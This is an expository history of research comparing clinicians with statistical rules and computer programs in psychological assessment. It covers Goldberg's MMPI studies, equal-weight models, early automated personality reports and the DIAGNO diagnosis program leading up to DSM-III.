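The researchers then showed judges the rule's answer for each profile and left them free to use it or not. The judges could have matched the rule's accuracy by copying its answers, but they sometimes overruled it and did worse. Because there were only two possible answers, their departures from the rule must have been wrong more often than right.

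Leli and Filskov (1984), in *Clinical Detection of Intellectual Deterioration Associated with Brain Damage*, ran a similar test on a different problem. Their rule compared a person's IQ separately with the levels expected from their education and their occupation, then combined the two comparisons. A score below expectation pointed to decline. The judges were five interns and five licensed psychologists who averaged nearly 14 years' experience in assessing brain function. They read 24 sets of intelligence test results, half from people with brain damage confirmed by medical tests, surgery or autopsy. Later they read the same 24 with the rule's answer printed on each.

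| | Without the rule | With the rule's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced psychologists | 58% | 75% |
| Interns | 63% | 67% |
| Rule by itself | | 83% |

The psychologists improved with the rule because they raised fewer false alarms. They correctly identified 11 of the 12 undamaged people, up from 6 on their own. They did no better at finding the damaged people, identifying 8 on their own and 7 with the rule, while the rule alone identified 9.

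These figures understate how well the psychologists did. Leli and Filskov counted a case as correct only if at least four of the five judges in a group got it right. Five judges who were each right 70% of the time, and who made their mistakes independently, would score only 53% as a group. When the psychologists were scored individually and could see the rule's answer, two of them equalled the rule and a third beat it by one case, 21 to 20. The group improved from 14 correct to 18 and remained two cases behind the rule, but with only 24 cases neither difference was statistically significant. The study is therefore only weak evidence that the rule helped experienced psychologists, or that they would have done better to always follow it. Goldberg's much larger set of profiles is stronger evidence for always following a rule, though researchers have had to ask the question again about physicians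 who consult a large language model.

### A model of the judge

An actuarial rule needs records of outcomes, and often there are none. Goldberg gives the example of a psychologist at a suicide prevention centre who rates each caller's risk from facts such as sex, past attempts and access to a weapon. The psychologist learns only occasionally what happened to a caller, so nobody can build a table from the outcomes.

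The centre does have the psychologist's own ratings. Someone can use a few hundred of them, along with the facts about each caller, to fit a regression equation that predicts the rating. The equation is a model of the judge, because its weights imitate how the psychologist usually combines the facts. It contains no information about who attempted suicide. Goldberg asked whether such a model could still predict better than the judge it imitates.

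An equation that imitates a clinician's ratings might be more accurate than the clinician, because people are inconsistent. A clinician who is bored one day and tired the next may rate the same profile differently. The equation leaves out that variation, which cannot make the ratings more accurate. But because it only adds up scores, it also leaves out any valid reading of the patterns among them. The equation is more accurate than the clinician only if removing the inconsistency helps more than ignoring the patterns hurts.

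An equation from the psychologist Kenneth Hammond and his colleagues makes it possible to compare the two. Dhami and Mumpower (2018), in *Kenneth R. Hammond's contributions to the study of judgment and decision making*, credit Hammond with bringing the "lens model" of his teacher Egon Brunswik to the study of clinical judgement. In this model, a judge sees a hidden fact only through a set of imperfect cues, rather as one sees an object through a lens. In the version Goldberg used, which Ledyard Tucker had rearranged, the equation is

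r = G × Rₑ × Rₛ + C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

The values below are averages over the 29 judges for all 861 patients.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| r | Correlation between the judge's ratings and the diagnoses (the validity coefficient) | .28 |
| Rₑ | How well the best linear equation predicts the diagnoses from the MMPI scales | .46 |
| Rₛ | How well a linear equation predicts the judge's own ratings from the scales | .77 |
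| G | Correlation between those two equations' predictions, or how nearly right the judge's weights are | .68 |
| C | Correlation between what the two equations leave unexplained, which is positive if the judge picks up valid patterns | .08 |

The first half of the equation is the accuracy a judge gets from adding up the scales, here .68 × .46 × .77 = .24. The second half is the accuracy from everything else, .08 × .89 × .64 = .05. They add up to .29, which differs from the observed .28 only because of rounding.

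Now put the judge's model in the judge's place. A linear equation predicts the model's ratings perfectly, because the model is a linear equation, so Rₛ becomes 1. The second half of the formula then vanishes, since √(1 − 1²) is zero, and the first half loses its last factor:

validity of the model = G × Rₑ = .68 × .46 = .31

Subtracting one equation from the other shows when the model wins:

G × Rₑ × (1 − Rₛ) > C × √(1 − Rₑ²) × √(1 − Rₛ²)

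The left side, about .07, is what the judge loses by applying his own weights inconsistently. The right side, about .05, is what he gains from patterns. For the average judge to match his model, C would have had to be about .13 instead of .08. Meehl was right that clinicians see something in the pattern, but he overestimated its value.

Individually, 25 of the 29 judges were less accurate than their own models. The result also held in cross-validation. When Goldberg fitted each model to about 86 profiles and tested it on the other 775, the models were more accurate than the judges in 72% of the comparisons. The margins were small, about .03 on average, and in setting E the judges did better than their models, .20 against .13. Replacing a clinician with a model of his own judgements is therefore unlikely to improve accuracy much, but it loses almost none and frees him to do other work.

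A model of the judge is a mechanical method but not an actuarial one, since it is built without data on outcomes. It is therefore somewhat reassuring for people who write automated clinical programs, because it shows that an expert's opinion can become more accurate simply by being applied consistently. The model also reproduces the expert's mistakes. Goldberg quotes a warning from Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who wrote on psychological tests and personnel decisions, that if judges share a misconception about a piece of information, the simulation will misuse it in the same way.

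Goldberg also averaged all 29 ratings of each profile. This composite reached .35, compared with .28 for the typical judge and .31 for the typical model, and it beat its own model, which reached .33. The lens-model equation explains why. Averaging cancels most of the random error, leaving little for a model to remove (Rₛ was .89 for the composite). It preserves the patterns the judges shared, and C rose to .13, but a model of the composite discards those patterns. A hospital using this method would have to pay 29 psychologists to read every profile, and the composite would still do worse than the Goldberg rule.

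### Equal weights

*The robust beauty of improper linear models in decision making* (Dawes, 1979) gave reason to doubt that the models succeeded because each had captured some of its judge's skill. Robyn Dawes, who had worked with Goldberg in Oregon, called a linear model "improper" if its weights did not come from fitting it to outcomes. A model of the judge is one example. Another gives every cue the same weight, once all are on a common scale and point in the right direction. Dawes also tried weights with the correct signs but random sizes.

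On Goldberg's profiles, models with random weights averaged .30, practically the same as the models of the judges. Those with equal weights reached .34. For a model to do this well, it seems, the judge only had to identify which scales point towards psychosis and which point away from it.

A small calculation makes this less surprising. Suppose that two cues correlate .5 with each other and that the best formula gives one of them twice the weight of the other. Someone who weights them equally gets totals that correlate .98 with the best formula's totals. The equal-weight formula therefore keeps 98% of the best formula's validity, even though its relative weights are badly off. But if the same person gets a sign wrong, subtracting the less important cue instead of adding it, the correlation drops to .19.

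Equal weights can predict better than fitted ones. Dawes studied psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty rated after some years in the programme. The admissions committee had judged them on their entrance examination scores, their undergraduate grades and the quality of their colleges. The committee's ratings correlated .19 with the later faculty ratings, and a model of the committee's judgements correlated .25. A regression equation reached .38 on new cases, and adding the three cues with equal weights reached .48. There were too few students to estimate the regression weights reliably, so those weights partly reflected accidents of the sample. Equal weights avoid this problem because they are not estimated from the data.

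The Goldberg rule is an equal-weight formula, since each of its five scales counts once, for or against. It reached .44, while the best possible set of eleven fitted weights reached .46 with the unfair advantage of being fitted to the same patients. Equal weights on all eleven scales reached only .34. The difference between .34 and .44 came from knowing which five scales to count, which Goldberg needed a file of diagnosed patients to find out. On this task, then, the judges needed help choosing what to look at as well as putting it together, although Dawes thought that people are good at the choosing.

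### What the judges had noticed

In Goldberg's analysis C was small but above zero, so the judges were getting something right that no linear formula contained, and nobody knew what it was. Goldberg checked 65 nonlinear rules that MMPI interpreters commonly used. Only one was significantly related to what the linear formula had missed, fewer than the three or so expected by chance.

Yoav Ganzach, a management researcher at Tel Aviv University, looked for the answer in the judges' ratings instead of their textbooks. Ganzach's earlier reanalysis, *Nonlinear models of clinical judgment*, had found that the ratings depended partly on scatter, meaning how far apart a patient's scores lie. Ganzach's 1998 article asks whether scatter also predicts the diagnosis. It computes one figure for the scales that went with psychosis in these data and another for the neurotic scales:

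scatter = √(sum of squared differences between each scale and the group's average)

Two patients might differ only on the paranoia and hypomania scales, with one scoring 65 on both and the other scoring 45 on paranoia and 85 on hypomania. A formula that weights the two scales equally gives both patients the same result, because each pair of scores adds up to 130. But the second patient looks manic, and under the diagnostic system of the time one strong psychotic symptom was enough for a diagnosis of psychosis. High scatter among the psychotic scales should therefore point to psychosis, and high scatter among the neurotic scales to neurosis.

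Ganzach added the two scatter figures to Goldberg's five scales, fitted the weights to Meehl and Dahlstrom's patients and tested the result on Meehl's 861. The correlation with the diagnosis rose from .44 to .46. With the two samples swapped, it rose from .41 to .45. Scatter predicted the diagnosis at least as well where the staff did not have the MMPI, so contamination does not explain the gain. Judges who gave more weight to scatter among the psychotic scales tended to have higher values of C, so their use of scatter was probably a good part of what they had been getting right.

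After 30 years of failed attempts to beat the linear rule, this result vindicated the clinicians' ability to spot patterns, though only modestly. An increase from .44 to .46 means explaining about 21% of the variation in diagnoses instead of 19%. The judges were too inconsistent in the rest of their judgement to benefit from the insight themselves, and it improved accuracy only when Ganzach put it into a formula. Goldberg had recommended a similar division of labour in 1970, with the human as a scientist who finds new cues and better ways of combining them. Someone still has to check each discovery against outcomes, because another of the judges' nonlinear habits, in how they combined the neurotic and psychotic scales, had no validity.

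The scatter rules may also work only for their period. According to Ganzach, they work because psychiatrists in the 1950s diagnosed psychosis from a single strong symptom. Both the MMPI and the diagnoses have changed since then, and neurosis ceased to be a main category in the American diagnostic manual in 1980. Ganzach replies, correctly, that old data can still show whether useful nonlinear rules exist, but such data are a poor guide to where a clinic should now set its cutoff. Even in the 1950s, the judges' task was simpler than a psychiatrist's, since every patient in Meehl's file had one of two clear diagnoses and the judges never had to decide whether a man was ill.

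## The Mayo Clinic program and the first automated personality reports

Goldberg's judges had to answer one question about each patient, with two possible answers. An ordinary psychological report describes a person more fully, for example as hostile, dependent, worried about his health or likely to resent advice. In 1955 Meehl asked whether a table could produce such a description as well as a clinician could. He called the usual practice the rule-of-thumb method: a psychologist looks at the profile, recalls similar patients and some research, and thinks until he can write a paragraph. The alternative was for a clerk to use a cookbook of ready-made descriptions, and Meehl admitted that "in my weaker moments it horrifies me".

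### Halbower's four recipes

Charles Halbower had just written a small cookbook for his doctoral thesis at Minnesota. It covered four types of profile, named after their highest scales, from a Veterans Administration outpatient clinic in Minneapolis. The three most common types there were 1-2-3 (hypochondriasis, depression and hysteria), 2-7 (depression and psychasthenia) and 1-3, the conversion V. Halbower added 8-7 (schizophrenia and psychasthenia) to include one type that looked nearly psychotic.

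He compared descriptions using a technique called a Q-sort. A clinician placed each of 154 statements on an eleven-step scale according to how well it fit the patient, with most statements near the middle and few at the ends. Some statements were plain ("is naive") and others technical ("utilizes intellectualization as a defense mechanism"). Two people who sorted the statements for the same patient could correlate their results, and a correlation of 1 meant that they agreed on every placement.

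For each type, Halbower drew nine patients at random. Their therapists, who had not seen the MMPI results, sorted the statements. If a patient had finished treatment, another clinician sorted them from the case folder. Halbower correlated the nine sorts with one another, picked the five patients who seemed most representative, and averaged their sorts to produce the recipe for every future patient with that type of profile.

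He then tested the recipes on eight new patients, one outpatient and one hospital inpatient of each type. He again measured accuracy against a sort by the patient's own therapist. For comparison, clinicians read the same profiles without meeting the patients. They ranged from first-year trainees to staff psychologists with six years' experience, some of whom had probably seen more than 2,000 MMPI profiles. None of their 25 readings was as accurate as the recipe for the same patient. The outpatient results below are correlations with the therapist's description.

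| Profile type | Recipe | Clinicians reading the profile | Pooled "average patient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 | .88 | .55 to .63 | .74 |
| 2-7 | .69 | .29 to .54 | .09 |
| 1-3 | .84 | .37 to .52 | .32 |
| 8-7 | .68 | .34 to .58 | .31 |

The recipes averaged .78 with the outpatients, and the clinicians averaged .48. With the inpatients, for whom the recipes were not designed, the recipes averaged .60 and the clinicians .41.

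The last column tests whether the cookbook had merely described a typical patient four times. Halbower asked four clinicians to describe their idea of the average patient and pooled the answers. This stereotype was a poor guide to three of the types, so those recipes must have contained something specific to the profile. But for the 1-2-3 patient, the stereotype was more accurate than any clinician who had looked at the test.

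The test was small, with eight patients and only one person representing each type of outpatient. The recipes also had an advantage that has little to do with the MMPI. Each recipe averaged five sorts, while each clinician worked alone, and averaging had already helped Goldberg's judges. It also helped Halbower's clinicians. Their separate descriptions of the average patient correlated .63 to .69 with the 1-2-3 outpatient's criterion, while their pooled description correlated .74. Some of the cookbook's lead therefore probably came from averaging. A clinic can fairly use this advantage, since it has to average the sorts only once and can then use the recipe for years.

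Meehl concluded that for much of this work the clinical interpreter "is a costly middleman who might better be eliminated". He expected the psychologists to be happier doing psychotherapy or research. He next wanted a larger cookbook, with recipes for the great majority of profiles a clinic sees.

### The program at the Mayo Clinic

Machines were already scoring personality tests. Moreland, who worked for a company that scored and interpreted tests, traces the practice to a 1930 device for scoring a vocational interest questionnaire, which needed 1,260 punched cards per person. In 1947 Elmer Hankes, a Minneapolis engineer, adapted an analogue computer to score the MMPI. These machines produced only scores, which a psychologist then had to interpret.

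The first program to interpret the numbers came from the Mayo Clinic, a large medical centre in Rochester, Minnesota. In *The aging MMPI*, Colligan, Osborne and colleagues (1984) date the proposal to 1959 and credit it to the psychologist Wendell Swenson, the psychiatrist Howard Rome and their colleagues. Hathaway co-authored the symposium that presented the system in 1962.

The patient marked answers on special IBM cards instead of an ordinary answer sheet. A scanner read the cards into the computer, which scored each scale, compared the scores with stored rules, and printed the statements whose conditions the scores met. Most conditions concerned how high the patient scored on a single scale. Reports of this type often do little more than turn the name of a scale into an adjective and add an adverb. Moreland's example for a high score on an anxiety scale is "Mr. Jones reports that he is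 very anxious."

Moreland defends such reports against the charge of simple-mindedness, arguing that a statement that only restates a score is as valid as the scale behind it, and that a busy reader can see at once which scores are abnormal. According to the Mayo team's March 1963 submission, *Automation Techniques in Personality Assessment*, the summary went to the medical consultant, the physician in charge of the patient. The test had become routine in the clinic's medical sections, and more than 20,000 patients had taken it since the program began in 1961.

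That is at least 170 patients a week. If a psychologist needs half an hour to read and write up a profile, 20,000 profiles would take 10,000 hours, or about five years' work for one person. The clinic seems unlikely to have paid for that much work when most of the patients had come about physical complaints. So the first automated interpreter probably took little work from psychologists. It gave physicians a few sentences about patients whom no psychologist would otherwise have assessed.

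Accounts of the program disagree about how many statements it could choose from. The team's 1963 account gives over 70, while Moreland gives 62 and cites articles that the team published in 1965. These figures probably describe different versions, because the team mentions many modifications since 1961. Some later summaries give 110 for the 1962 system, which is harder to explain because it would mean the team cut the library by up to a third within about a year. The 1963 account also describes the statements as depending on the "configural pattern" of the profile, while Moreland classes the report as one that treats each scale separately. These descriptions could both be true if the program resembled a version made for another hospital, which had a main set of single-scale statements and a supplement that combined scales.

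That hospital was the Institute of Living, a psychiatric hospital in Hartford, Connecticut. Glueck and Reznikoff (1965), in *Comparison of Computer-Derived Personality Profile and Projective Psychological Test Findings*, describe 60 statements, each tied to a low, normal, mild, moderate or marked score on a single scale. Sixty statements would cover twelve scales at five levels each. "Modifier" statements drew on two or more scales.

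Glueck and Reznikoff had five psychologists compare the computer's statements with their own findings from projective tests, in which patients respond to ambiguous material such as inkblots. The psychologists rated their agreement with each statement on a six-point scale and agreed far more often than chance would predict. However, they could see the statements they were rating, and vague statements are easy to reconcile with findings from projective tests. The least experienced psychologists tended to agree most, perhaps because they deferred to the computer or because the others knew enough to find fault with its statements.

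The psychologists accepted statements about high scores more readily than those about low and normal ones. This fits the origin of the scales in patients' answers. A high score means that someone answers as those patients did, but a programmer who has to print something about a low score knows only that the person does not answer that way, so the statement is mostly a guess.

In a stricter test in 1972, which Moreland reviews, Hedlund, Morgan and Master checked a 59-statement version of the Hartford program against the final hospital summaries of 100 psychiatric inpatients at a military hospital. Only 38 of the statements appeared in these patients' reports, so more than a third went untested. The false positive rate, for symptoms that the computer reported but the summaries did not, was 62%. Some of these false positives may reflect incomplete summaries, because clinicians record fewer symptoms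 in a file than they report when asked at the time, and a summary of a whole hospital stay may omit a symptom that was acute on the day of the test. Even with a generous allowance for this, 62% is a poor result for a program whose statements were supposed to stay close to the scores.

### Fowler's reports by mail

A psychiatrist in private practice had no Mayo computer down the hall. Raymond Fowler, a psychologist at the University of Alabama, wrote a program that could serve such a reader, and in 1965 the drug company Roche Laboratories set up the Roche Psychiatric Service Institute to sell its reports. It was the first national service of its kind. A clinician mailed in the patient's answers and received an interpretation. The institute operated for 17 years, and Moreland estimates that about a quarter of the eligible psychiatrists and psychologists in the United States used it. (Butcher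 (2017), in *Highlights from MMPI History*, lists the program under 1967, the year in which Fowler published an article on it subtitled "The automated psychologist".)

Unlike the Mayo statements, Fowler's reports were connected prose in professional language, modelled on the letter a consultant might send to a colleague. Their appeal was access to an expert whom the average practitioner would never meet. In *The Current Status of Computer Interpretation of Psychological Tests* (1969), Fowler presented computer interpretation as a way to get more out of scarce mental health staff.

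Prose of this kind needs many more sentences than a list does. The Caldwell Report, a competing service that began around 1970, had more than 30,000 sentences by 1984, according to its author. Prose also needs rules that combine several scales. One such rule, which Moreland prints in full, produces the job-screening comment that a person "may keep problems to himself too much". The table shows an invented applicant whose scores trigger this rule. Hy2, Hy3, Hy5 and D5 are subscales made from some of the items on the hysteria and depression scales, and R is a supplementary scale.

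| Condition | Applicant's T-scores | Met |
|---|---|---|
| L and K are both higher than F | L 56, K 62, F 48 | Yes |
| F is below 55 | F 48 | Yes |
| D, Pa, Pt and Sc are all below 65 | 58, 53, 60, 57 | Yes |
| At least one of these: Hy above 69; Hy2 above 63; Hy above 64 with Hy3 or Hy5 above 59; R above 59; D5 above 59 | Hy 66, Hy5 61 | Yes |

The reasoning is presumably that this man presents himself well and admits to little distress, but shows some signs of holding things in. If his psychasthenia score (Pt) rises from 60 to 65, the comment disappears, although being slightly more anxious does not obviously make a man more open. Each cutoff in the rule is an empirical claim. Moreland points out that someone would have to validate each one, and a program with thousands of sentences contains a great many cutoffs.

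The American Psychiatric Association's *Automation and Data Processing in Psychiatry* (1971), a task force report, observed that most psychiatrists viewed computers with suspicion and still discussed whether machines would replace clinicians. It also found that many psychiatrists used the mail-in MMPI services and apparently found them valuable. The reports cost less than an experienced interpreter and were available in places where nobody could test a patient. Opinion was divided on whether the narratives were as good as a human's. The task force was not entirely neutral, since Glueck was a member, but it did not treat the services' popularity as an answer to that question. Researchers who tried to settle it with evidence had little success before the psychologist Joseph Matarazzo attacked the whole industry in the 1980s.

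### An expert thinking aloud

Fowler based his rules on published research and his own experience. In the early 1960s the psychologist Benjamin Kleinmuntz tried to extract rules from another expert. He recorded a skilled interpreter thinking aloud while sorting MMPI profiles to pick out maladjusted college students, then turned the reasoning into if-then rules that a computer could follow.

Goldberg's model of the judge also imitated an expert, but Goldberg worked only from the judges' ratings. Kleinmuntz's method can capture rules that a linear equation cannot, such as a condition that matters only when some other score is high, but it depends on the expert's ability to explain himself. People follow rules they cannot state, as Meehl had said of therapists interpreting dreams. An interpreter who thinks aloud may leave out part of what he does, or give a textbook reason for a choice he made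 on other grounds.

Moreland lists Kleinmuntz's 1963 study and Goldberg's studies of psychosis and neurosis among those that fulfilled the promise of the automated clinician. These studies give only weak support to the reports that Roche was mailing out. Goldberg's rule was derived from diagnosed patients, so it was actuarial and did not automate a clinician's judgement. Both men's programs also made a single judgement that a researcher could mark right or wrong. Sorting students into two groups successfully does not show that a computer can write two accurate pages about one of them. Moreland also cites a 1968 paper by Kleinmuntz as a counterexample.

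### Why the actuary did not come

Psychologists did write the kind of cookbook Meehl had called for. The two best known were by Philip Marks and William Seeman (1963) and by Harold Gilberstadt and Jan Duker (1965). Butcher describes the first as a guide for outpatients and the second as one for inpatients. Each defined a set of profile types and listed the characteristics of patients who had them. Anyone could have turned these books into the actuarial computer program that Meehl had in mind.

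The cookbooks did not cover most patients. Moreland reports that even when Payne and Wiggins combined the two cookbooks in 1968, they could not classify the majority of profiles. They classified more when they ignored some of the rules, but never the whole sample.

The definition of the conversion V, with its limits on nearly every scale, shows how this happens. Suppose a profile with the right two peaks must also meet five other conditions, and 80% of such profiles meet each one. If the conditions are independent, only about a third of the profiles (.8⁵ = .33) will meet all five. Halbower's miniature had seemed promising because its four codes made up 58% of the profiles at his clinic. But that figure includes every profile with the right high scales, even those that didn't meet the other requirements of his recipes.

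Looser definitions cover more patients, but those patients are less alike, so fewer statements are true of them all. Adding more types requires studying more patients. Ten clinical scales form 45 pairs. At Halbower's rate of nine patients a type, a recipe for each pair would require 405 patients, each with a therapist willing to sort 154 statements, and finding enough patients with the rare pairs might take years.

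Moreland reports that the recipes also lost accuracy where patients differed from the original sample in age, background or rates of various disorders. Halbower's recipes had likewise become less accurate when he took them from the outpatient clinic to the hospital, although they still did better there than the clinicians. A clinic that bought a cookbook could not know how much accuracy it would lose without doing its own study, and a clinic able to do that was nearly able to write its own cookbook.

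Fowler's "automated clinician" got around both obstacles. An expert can always think of something to say about an unusual profile, so every customer gets a report. The expert can also program the computer to adjust for a patient's age or sex. Fowler assumed that whoever wrote such a program would know more than the average psychologist who used it. This was reasonable in the 1960s, because few people had access to a computer and a program needed an institution's support. Moreland thought the microcomputer had made the assumption less safe, since by the 1980s almost anyone could write and sell an interpretation program.

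The cookbooks gave no interpretation for profiles they could not classify. Fowler's program did interpret them, but nobody had collected evidence on these profiles, so it had to rely most on opinion there. The Roche reports described them in the same confident prose as the other profiles.

### Lachar's tables

David Lachar later developed actuarial rules that covered every profile, in his program for the Personality Inventory for Children. He abandoned profile types and, using the Mayo team's system as a model, interpreted one scale at a time. This worked because every child has a score on every scale.

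Unlike the Mayo team, Lachar took his statements from descriptions he had gathered of 431 children. He started collecting these before the test was published, so there was no clinical lore about it that he could use. The descriptions covered 322 facts about each child, and he correlated every fact with each of 20 scales to decide which facts to tabulate. Later he added paragraphs for common combinations of high scores.

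Moreland reprints the correlations between clinicians' ratings of impulsiveness and the delinquency scale, which were .25 in one half of the sample and .39 in the other.

| T-score on the delinquency scale | Children rated impulsive |
|---|---|
| 30–59 | 40% |
| 60–69 | 57% |
| 70–79 | 61% |
| 80–89 | 72% |
| 90–99 | 76% |
| 100–109 | 72% |
| 110–119 | 84% |
| Above 120 | 100% |
| All children | 68% |

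The program calls a child impulsive if the score is above 79, and 79% of the children who scored above that cutoff were impulsive. Readers can therefore tell how far to trust the description, which they could not do with any Roche report. But a program that ignored the test and called every child impulsive would have been right 68% of the time, so the score adds only 11 percentage points. Most of the children just below the cutoff were also impulsive.

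Lachar's figures come from one teaching clinic, and they depend on how common impulsiveness was there. If the scale separated impulsive children from others equally well at a second clinic, where only 30% were impulsive, the sentence would be true of about 43% of the children who received it. This figure follows from the algebra Meehl used for brain damage. The second clinic would need its own table to discover it.

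## Programs that diagnosed and interviewed psychiatric patients

The MMPI programs worked from a patient's true-false answers and mostly described personality. In 1968 the psychiatrist Robert Spitzer and the psychologist Jean Endicott published DIAGNO, a program that named the patient's disorder. They wanted diagnoses to be consistent. Two psychiatrists could notice the same symptoms and still name different disorders, because they defined schizophrenia or depression differently. In the paper that introduced DIAGNO, Spitzer argued that a computer eliminates this source of disagreement, since it always reaches the same diagnosis from the same data.

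### One patient's route through DIAGNO

DIAGNO diagnosed patients from a clinician's ratings. The clinician held a standard interview and rated what he saw and heard. AMSNY's *Third edition of the Diagnostic Statistical Manual (DSM III)*, a page on research at New York's medical schools, identifies the interview as the Psychiatric Status Schedule. The ratings were converted into scores on scales such as guilt or speech disorganization. The program then put the scores, with the patient's age, sex and hospital history, through a series of true-or-false tests. Each result ruled out one or more diagnoses and determined which test came next. Spitzer and Endicott modelled this decision tree on differential diagnosis, in which a physician eliminates possible diseases one by one. They took the rules from clinical knowledge rather than records of outcomes, so DIAGNO was an automated clinical program.

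Spitzer and Endicott (1975), in *Computer Applications in Psychiatry*, print four of the decisions, enough to follow an invented patient through them. She is 52, has never been in a psychiatric hospital, is severely depressed and hears a voice. Decision 11 tests for psychosis and requires any one of several conditions. She meets one because her score for delusions and hallucinations is 3 and the cutoff is 2. She then goes on to decision 12, which tests for psychotic depression and requires her to meet all of its conditions.

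| Condition | Patient's scores | Met |
|---|---|---|
| No visual hallucinations and no elation | 0 and 0 | Yes |
| Speech disorganization below 4 | 1 | Yes |
| Depression-suicide above 3, or above 4 when added to guilt | Depression-suicide 4, guilt 2 | Yes |
| Does not hear voices while free of guilt | Voices 1, guilt 2 | Yes |
| Older than 25 | 52 | Yes |
| At least one of: retardation-withdrawal above 2, agitation-excitement above 2, depression-anxiety above 20, total score above 50 | Retardation-withdrawal 3 | Yes |

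Decision 13 is based on age and history. She is a woman over 45 with no earlier admission, so the program prints "involutional reaction", a term of the time for severe depression that first appears in later life. If she were 44, it would have printed "psychotic depressive reaction".

If the interviewer had rated her guilt at 0 instead of 2, she would not have met the fourth condition. She also does not meet the test for mania at decision 14, so she would have reached decision 15 with psychotic depression already excluded. Under this rule, an absence of guilt counts against depression only if the patient hears voices. MMPI interpreters had claimed to use configural rules of this kind, but Goldberg had not found one that beat simple addition.

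Other teams derived their rules from patients whose diagnoses they already knew. One method, based on Bayes' theorem, required estimates of how often each symptom occurs in each disorder. *Computer Diagnosis in Psychiatry* gives the example of how common disturbed reality testing is in paranoid schizophrenia and in alcoholism. Another method, the discriminant function, measured how far a patient's scores lay from those typical of each diagnosis. In 1972 the statistician Joseph Fleiss, with Spitzer and others, compared both methods with the tree. All three agreed with the clinical diagnosis about equally well on new patients from a similar population, but the tree did better on patients from an entirely different one.

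One likely reason is that the tree had not been fitted to the chance features of a particular sample, which is also why Dawes's equal weights held up so well. It also had an easier task than Goldberg's formulas, because it was modelled on the way psychiatrists reason and then tested on whether it reached the same conclusions as a psychiatrist.

### Agreement beyond chance

Psychiatrists' agreement with one another was a modest standard for the programs to meet. In *Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnoses*, a 1962 study by Aaron Beck and colleagues, pairs of psychiatrists independently examined 153 patients. They agreed on the specific diagnosis in 54% of cases, and in 81% of the cases where both felt certain.

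Such percentages are hard to interpret, because two people who guess will sometimes agree. In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed a statistic, kappa, that allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Spitzer, Fleiss and Cohen worked together on applying kappa to psychiatric diagnosis. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected from guessing. If two psychiatrists each diagnosed schizophrenia in 70 of 100 patients at random, they would agree on about 58 patients (.7 × .7 + .3 × .3 = .58). If they agreed on 80, kappa would be (.80 − .58)/(1 − .58), or about .52. On a ward where each diagnosed schizophrenia in only 10 of 100 patients, random diagnoses would match 82% of the time. Agreement of 80% would then be slightly worse than guessing, and the two would never have given the diagnosis to the same patient.

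*DIAGNO II*, the paper on the second version of the DIAGNO program, reports that on 100 patients the program agreed with clinicians as well as clinicians agreed with each other. The third version also took account of the patient's past, could give more than one diagnosis, and chose from 79 categories in the official manual. A data system that served psychiatric hospitals in several states used it. *Can the Computer Assist Clinicians in Psychiatric Diagnosis?* (1974) compared its diagnoses of 100 patients with those of a therapist and of the paper's senior author. The program and the therapist agreed on 65 patients, and the senior author agreed with both on 56.

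### No independent answer

By those figures, the program and the therapist disagreed on 35 patients, and nobody could say which was right. In nine more cases the senior author apparently rejected a diagnosis that the program and the therapist shared, and he too could have been wrong. A surgeon who suspects appendicitis can look at the appendix, but psychiatrists had no comparable way to check a diagnosis. If the clinician's diagnosis is the criterion, the program counts as wrong whenever the two differ, so the comparison can never show that the program is more accurate.

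A program that is more accurate than clinicians can agree with them more often than they agree with one another. Suppose there are two possible disorders and each clinician diagnoses 80% of patients correctly, making mistakes independently of the others. Two clinicians will then agree on 68% of patients (.8 × .8 + .2 × .2), while a perfect program will agree with either of them on 80%. But a program that repeated mistakes the clinicians shared could agree with them just as often, so high agreement does not show that a program is closer to the truth.

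By 1974 DIAGNO's makers were examining the limits of diagnosis itself and preparing a paper called "Constraints on the validity of computer diagnosis". Spitzer and Fleiss (1974) write in *A Re-analysis of the Reliability of Psychiatric Diagnosis* that a reliable classification may still be useless, but "assuredly an unreliable system must be invalid". DIAGNO was perfectly reliable only in that it always gave the same answer for the same ratings. Two interviewers could still rate the same patient's guilt differently, and researchers checked the program against clinicians' diagnoses that were themselves inconsistent.

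A year later Spitzer and Endicott rejected the common view that psychiatric facts are too subtle for a computer. They argued that any concept someone can define can go into a program, even ego strength or a therapist's empathy. The obstacle, in their view, was that psychiatrists knew too little about how symptoms, diagnoses, treatments and the course of an illness were related. This seems right, and it applies equally to psychiatrists who diagnose without a computer.

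### DSM-III and the program

In 1974 Spitzer took charge of the third edition of the American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM-III). The second edition's descriptions were short and often vague, but the third, published in 1980, gave explicit criteria for nearly every disorder. For major depression, a patient needed roughly five of nine listed symptoms nearly every day for two weeks. A computer could apply that rule, which resembles one of DIAGNO's branches, but the resemblance alone does not show that the manual grew out of the program.

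Spitzer's own accounts do not support this. In *The Development of Diagnostic Criteria in Psychiatry*, a recollection from 1989, he traces the criteria to a group at Washington University in St. Louis, which produced rules for 15 disorders in 1972. He, Endicott and the St. Louis psychiatrist Eli Robins then revised and extended those rules. Computers play no part in this account. In *A Manual for Diagnosis and Statistics*, an interview he gave before work on the fifth edition began, Spitzer (2020) again credits St. Louis. He adds that he had "no particular interest in psychiatric diagnosis" before about 1971, although he had already co-written a diagnostic program. He may have forgotten how much the earlier work had occupied him.

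When Spitzer and colleagues argued for putting criteria into DSM-III, they identified differences in clinicians' criteria as the largest source of unreliable diagnosis. Spitzer had built DIAGNO to remove the same problem by giving fixed rules to a computer, and he now wanted to give fixed rules to psychiatrists. The St. Louis group had arrived at fixed procedures separately. *The Development of the Feighner Criteria* quotes a member's memory of a 1950s suicide study that put every question in a printed booklet, a method that Freudians dismissed as "too mechanistic".

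Agreement improved under the new manual, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. In early field trials, overall kappa for the main disorders was .78 when two clinicians took part in the same interview and .66 when they held separate interviews. *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability* (2018) notes that clinicians in those trials chose which patients to include, and that the organizers took it on trust that the two assessments were independent. Spitzer himself later said that "we initially exaggerated how much improvement it made".

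Once the rules were explicit, programs could match psychiatrists fairly easily. In *Comparison of Composite International Diagnostic Interview and clinical DSM‐III‐R criteria checklist diagnoses*, Janca, Robins and colleagues compared a fully scripted interview with psychiatrists who filled in a checklist of the manual's criteria, and found a kappa of .78. The study included only 20 interviews, and the psychiatrists had watched or conducted them, so both methods relied on the same answers. The agreement also did not show whether the manual's categories were the right ones.

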